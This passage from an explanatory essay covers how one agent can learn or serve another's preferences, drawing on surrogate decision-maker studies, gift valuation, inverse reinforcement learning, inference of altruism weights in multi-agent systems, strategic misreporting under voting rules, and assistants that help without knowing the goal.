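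Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler also tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent, so surrogates who knew the patient personally did no better than a rule that used no information about the patient. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

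High agreement can also be misleading. A later study of strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and asked their surrogates to predict the answer. The surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and the same proportion of surrogates predicted that they would. Independent answers at that rate would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Only five patients said they would not want the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. *Kappa* measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for a question about joining a certain type of clinical trial.

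*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies, found similar error rates, with a median agreement of 71 per cent and a range from 33 to 100. However, one study in the review found that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences, so the 2006 result may not hold everywhere.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. About 27 per cent were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, and others admitted that they had no idea. Yet more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. Still, on three questions about treatment, the most confident people averaged about half a correct answer more than those who said they didn't know their partner's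 wishes well. Meier and colleagues also note that surrogates frequently project their own preferences onto the patient.

According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, so even someone who knew all of a patient's old answers would sometimes choose wrongly. Some researchers hope to do better with language models trained on a patient's digital traces, such as social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes and criticises this proposal. Researchers have not yet established whether AI predicts patients' preferences better than surrogates do.

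Gifts provide evidence from less dramatic choices. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, asked Yale students to estimate what their holiday gifts had cost and what the gifts were worth to them, leaving out sentimental value. In the first survey, 86 students thought their gifts had cost $438 on average but would have paid $313 for them. In the second, 58 students said how much cash would be as good as each gift, a question that usually produces higher values. By this measure, gifts other than cash were worth 84 per cent of their price on average.

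| Giver | Value of gifts other than cash, as a share of price | Share of gifts given as cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 99% | 6% |
| Parents | 87% | 10% |
| Siblings | 86% | 6% |
| Aunts and uncles | 64% | 14% |
| Grandparents | 63% | 42% |

Grandparents gave cash far more often than anyone else, which suggests they knew how little they understood about what the recipients wanted. An altruist who values a dollar for B at more than a dollar of their own should give B cash. If B values a present at only 63 per cent of its price, the altruism weight has to be above 1.6 for the present to be worth buying.

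These figures are rough because the students had to guess the prices, and the estimate for friends is based on only 31 gifts. They also leave out sentimental value. *The Gift Giving Debate* (econlife, 2019) reports that two other economists used an auction, included sentimental value, and found that giving added as much as 35 per cent. So the givers may have judged their relationship with the recipient better than they judged the recipient's tastes.

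People also impose their ideals on others. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels let people decide which smaller, earlier payments and larger, later payments someone else could choose from. Many removed the smaller, earlier payments and believed that this helped the other person. They acted as if they wanted the other person to live up to the aspirations they had for themselves, which is the commenter's last mistake. They weren't mainly removing options that they had trouble resisting themselves.

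### Working backwards from behaviour

A could watch what B does instead of guessing what B values. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm takes observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward.

Many rewards usually fit B's behaviour. If B's reward is always 0, everything B does is as good as anything else, so this reward fits any behaviour. Researchers often exclude it by assuming that B makes mistakes, but makes larger ones less often. If the total value of an action is Q, B chooses the action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With a β of 1, B chooses an action worth 1 more than its only alternative about 73 per cent of the time. B's preferences then affect how often it makes each choice, so a reward that is always 0 no longer fits.

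Some ambiguity remains even if we know these probabilities exactly. Suppose B discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step, and we add 9 to its reward for entering the kitchen, subtract 1 for each step it stays there, and subtract 10 when it leaves. If B leaves on the next step, the change is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If B stays for one step first, the change is worth 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10, which is also 0. The same is true of any longer visit, so B behaves exactly as before. We therefore can't tell from B's behaviour whether it likes entering the kitchen and hates leaving it.

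Altruism adds another ambiguity. Suppose A can do B a favour that costs A *c* and gives B a benefit of 2. If A's altruism weight is λ and β is 1, the log odds that A helps are 2λ − *c*. If A helps 73 per cent of the time, the log odds are 1, and at least three explanations fit. Observing how often A helps a second partner, C, who gains 4 from the same favour, can distinguish between them.

| Explanation | How often A helps B | How often A helps C |
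|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1, favour costs A 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Weight of 1/2, favour costs A nothing | 73% | 88% |
| Weight of 0, A enjoys the favour as much as a gain of 1 | 73% | 73% |

### Watching agents in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to agents whose personal payoffs are also unknown. They call these payoffs *intrinsic rewards*. In a group of *n* agents, agent *i* tries to earn

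Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' intrinsic rewards)

With two agents, this is the familiar weighted sum x + λy. The weight λ is the same whoever the other agents are.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents are in a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent follows the exponential rule above, given how the others behave. They show that observing a single group does not resolve the kitchen ambiguity, even if we already know every agent's altruism weight. Observing A with a different partner can resolve it, because the effects of A's actions on the situation depend partly on what the partner does. A change in A's rewards that cancels out with one partner may not cancel out with another.

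Their *rank condition* sets how different the partners have to be. For each of A's actions, let T be the table of probabilities of moving from any state to any other when B is the partner, and let T′ be the corresponding table for C. We put I − γT next to I − γT′, where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor, and stack the results for all of A's actions. With |S| states, the stack has 2|S| columns, and its rank (the number of independent columns) must be 2|S| − 1. The rank can't be higher, because adding the same constant to all of A's rewards never changes A's behaviour. If B and C behave identically, the two halves of the stack are the same and the rank is at most |S|, so the second partner reveals nothing new.

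If every agent appears in two groups that meet this condition, then by their theorem we can identify each agent's altruism weight exactly and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form these groups. For example, in a two-player game with agents A and B, we can add C and watch A with B, B with C, and A with C.

The condition isn't quite sufficient, because A must also be able to affect the others. Suppose B cares only about dancing and C only about singing, and nothing can stop them. They may behave differently enough to meet the rank condition, but since A can't help or harm either of them, we learn nothing about A's altruism.

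Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two methods. The *direct* method computes the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks whether it would produce the observed behaviour. The *policy-based* method estimates how each agent behaves, then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour close to a good response to the other agents.

The direct method has to predict which equilibrium the agents will play. The rewards don't always determine a unique quantal response equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis say they do. For example, if two players each get 1 for making the same choice and β is 4, they might both choose left about 98 per cent of the time, both choose right about 98 per cent of the time, or both choose at random. The policy-based method avoids this problem by taking the others' observed behaviour as given.

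They tested both methods on randomly generated games with three players and 512 states. Three of four agents played at a time, which made four possible groups, and the altruism weights ranged from −5 to 5. Every method got 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either from one group or divided among all four. The table gives the average squared error in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

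| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based (best version) | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | Not tested | 3.313 |

The policy-based method needed several groups to do well, but the direct method was already fairly accurate with one. The direct method was less reliable in games with four players. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted the earlier methods to use altruism weights but didn't extend them to several groups, so part of the gap is due to the earlier methods having less varied data.

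An error of 0.024 is also larger than it looks. It means being wrong by about half a unit on the scale from −5 to 5, which in our prisoner's dilemma is the difference between a selfish player and one who is ready to cooperate.

### A kinder partner that doesn't help

An experiment in a simulated kitchen shows what can happen when a helper gets these estimates wrong. Three chefs worked in pairs. One got a reward for delivering food, one for cooking it, and one for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. An AI learned from recordings of the chefs, then replaced one chef in a pair. The AI had a new altruism weight, between −8 and 8, and the remaining chef now acted selfishly.

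With the policy-based method and recordings of all three pairs, the AI helped its partner more as the weight on the partner's reward rose, almost exactly like an AI that knew the true rewards. With MAMQL, raising the weight didn't help the partner and sometimes made things worse. A higher weight makes an AI pursue its estimate of the partner's reward harder, which does harm if the estimate is wrong.

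Varying the partners mattered more here than the choice of method. The error in how well the partner did was 0.025 for the policy-based method with three pairs, 0.330 for the same method with one pair, and 0.450 for MAMQL. Each result averages only five runs.

### When the agents misjudge each other

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents already know each other's intrinsic rewards. They consider this reasonable for individuals who know each other well, and point out that agents without this knowledge would change their behaviour as they learned about one another. But the people in the surrogate studies were mostly relatives and partners, and they were wrong about a third of the time.

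Suppose, for example, that A chooses between two actions that affect only B. One gives B 2 and the other gives B −1, but A mixes them up. If A has an altruism weight of 1 and β is 1, A chooses the harmful action 95 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that A knows B's tastes will conclude that A's weight is −1, and that A wants to hurt B as much as it wants to help itself.

If A instead correctly judges which option is better for B 68 per cent of the time, like the surrogates, A will choose the better one about 66 per cent of the time. The observer then infers a weight of about 0.23 instead of 1. More partners won't correct this if A makes the same kind of mistake about all of them. The experiments couldn't reveal the problem because the simulated agents knew each other's rewards.

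Favouritism causes a similar error. In the example with two partners, A might enjoy C's company more than B's, and have a weight of 1/2 for B and 3/4 for C. If the favour costs A nothing, A helps B 73 per cent of the time and C 95 per cent, exactly as if A had a weight of 1 for both and the favour cost 1.

The altruism weight also needs a unit of reward, which the shared β provides. One unit is the amount of reward that makes an agent's choices more reliable by a fixed amount. If B is really twice as erratic as the others, the observer, who assumes the same β for everyone, will infer that B cares half as much about everything as B really does. The observer will then need twice the altruism weight to explain A's kindness to B.

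### Asking

A could also ask B, but B may have a reason to exaggerate, even to an altruist. Suppose a lift to the airport would lower A's welfare by 3 and raise B's by 4. If A gives B's welfare half the weight of A's own, A would refuse, since half of 4 is less than 3. But if B claims that the lift would raise B's welfare by 8, A agrees.

The problem gets worse when A has to satisfy several people. Suppose A picks a film for B and C by asking each to give their favourite a 10 and their least favourite a 0, then adding the scores.

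| | Film X | Film Y | Film Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's true score | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| C's true score | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Honest total | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| Total if B scores Y at 0 | 14 | 10 | 0 |

If both are honest, they see Y. If B pretends to hate Y, they see X instead, which is worth 3 more to B and 6 less to C. Fixing the ends of the scale doesn't prevent this, because B can still lie about the film in the middle, which wouldn't exist if there were only two films.

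The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that pick one outcome from people's reported rankings without using chance. If people might rank the outcomes in any order and at least three outcomes can win, every such rule either always gives one person their way or sometimes lets someone gain by lying. Allan Gibbard proved a more general version that covers scores and other kinds of report.

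The theorem doesn't imply that people will lie, since a useful lie may require knowing what the others will report. It also allows rules under which nobody gains by lying, when people's preferences have a simpler structure. Suppose three people want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. If A sets the heating to the average, the third person can ask for 31 degrees and get 23. If A uses the middle request, nobody can gain by lying.

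*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger and colleagues (2020), describes a robot that watches several people work for themselves, infers what each of them wants, and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. To mislead the robot, a person has to work towards things they value less. Suppose B could gain 6 from the robot's later help by pretending to prefer pears to apples, but would lose 1 for each hour spent picking pears. Lying would leave B worse off if the robot took over after ten hours, but better off if it took over after four.

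Fickinger and colleagues prove that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the total through their own work. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because each person's work affects their payoff in a known way, which limits how they can rank the outcomes. But the method works better the less people need the robot, and it still adds their payoffs in a common unit.

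### Helping without knowing the goal

A may be able to help B without finding out exactly what B wants. *Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, describes an agent that finishes its own task in a world that others will use afterwards. The agent needs only a list of *value functions*, which give the total reward that someone could expect from each state of the world, and a probability for each. It doesn't need to know who the others are. When it finishes, it gets its own reward plus a *caring coefficient* times the average value of the final state for others.

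A's reward can use the average over what B might value, but there are other options. Suppose A can leave a tool in B's garage, in B's shed, or halfway between them. The garage is worth 10 to B if B is repairing the car and 0 if B is gardening, and the shed is the reverse. Halfway is worth 4 either way. If the two activities are equally likely, the garage and the shed average 5 each, so either is better than halfway. Under a worst-case version of the reward, halfway is best. Another version penalises A for leaving others worse off than at the start but gives it nothing for making them better off, which discourages harm without encouraging help.

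Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version in which two agents act at the same time and both must use the only key to a factory. The second agent follows a fixed routine, and the first learns with different caring coefficients.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
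| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

These thresholds follow the usual rule for a weighted sum. Returning the key takes 1 from the agent and gives the other agent 90, while going second takes 8 and gives the other agent 8. A tiny amount of concern is therefore enough to secure nearly all of the benefit here, so the agent doesn't need a precise altruism weight.

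Too much concern for one agent can hurt another. In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. If the first agent's coefficient for the second agent is 1, it walks around the garden. If the coefficient is 10, it also takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path.

The method has other weaknesses, most of which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind may avoid finishing. They prove that this won't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can always finish, but it can happen otherwise. Someone also has to give the agent a list of value functions that the others might have, and they don't explain where a realistic list would come from. They note that different agents' rewards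 may be on very different scales.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022) reward a helper for increasing the number of states that another agent can reach in the future. The helper might open a door, for instance, without knowing whether the other agent wants to go through it. In three simulated environments, these helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention a similar result from 2020 by Du and colleagues, who rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much control the person has over what happens. In some cases this worked better than trying to infer the person's goal.

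Counting options works when the same help would serve many possible goals, including B's. It can fail when B cares about one particular option. Suppose A can open either a door to ten empty rooms or a door to the room with B's dinner. If A counts reachable rooms, it will open the door to the empty ones. B may also want fewer options, as when someone asks a friend to hide their cigarettes.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) put an assistant in small simulated worlds with more than one person. When the assistant maximised one person's empowerment, it could greatly reduce another's control and reward. Maximising their joint empowerment reduced the harm, but the first person got less reward. The assistant did not need to know what either person wanted, but its designers still had to decide how much of one person's freedom to give up for the other's.
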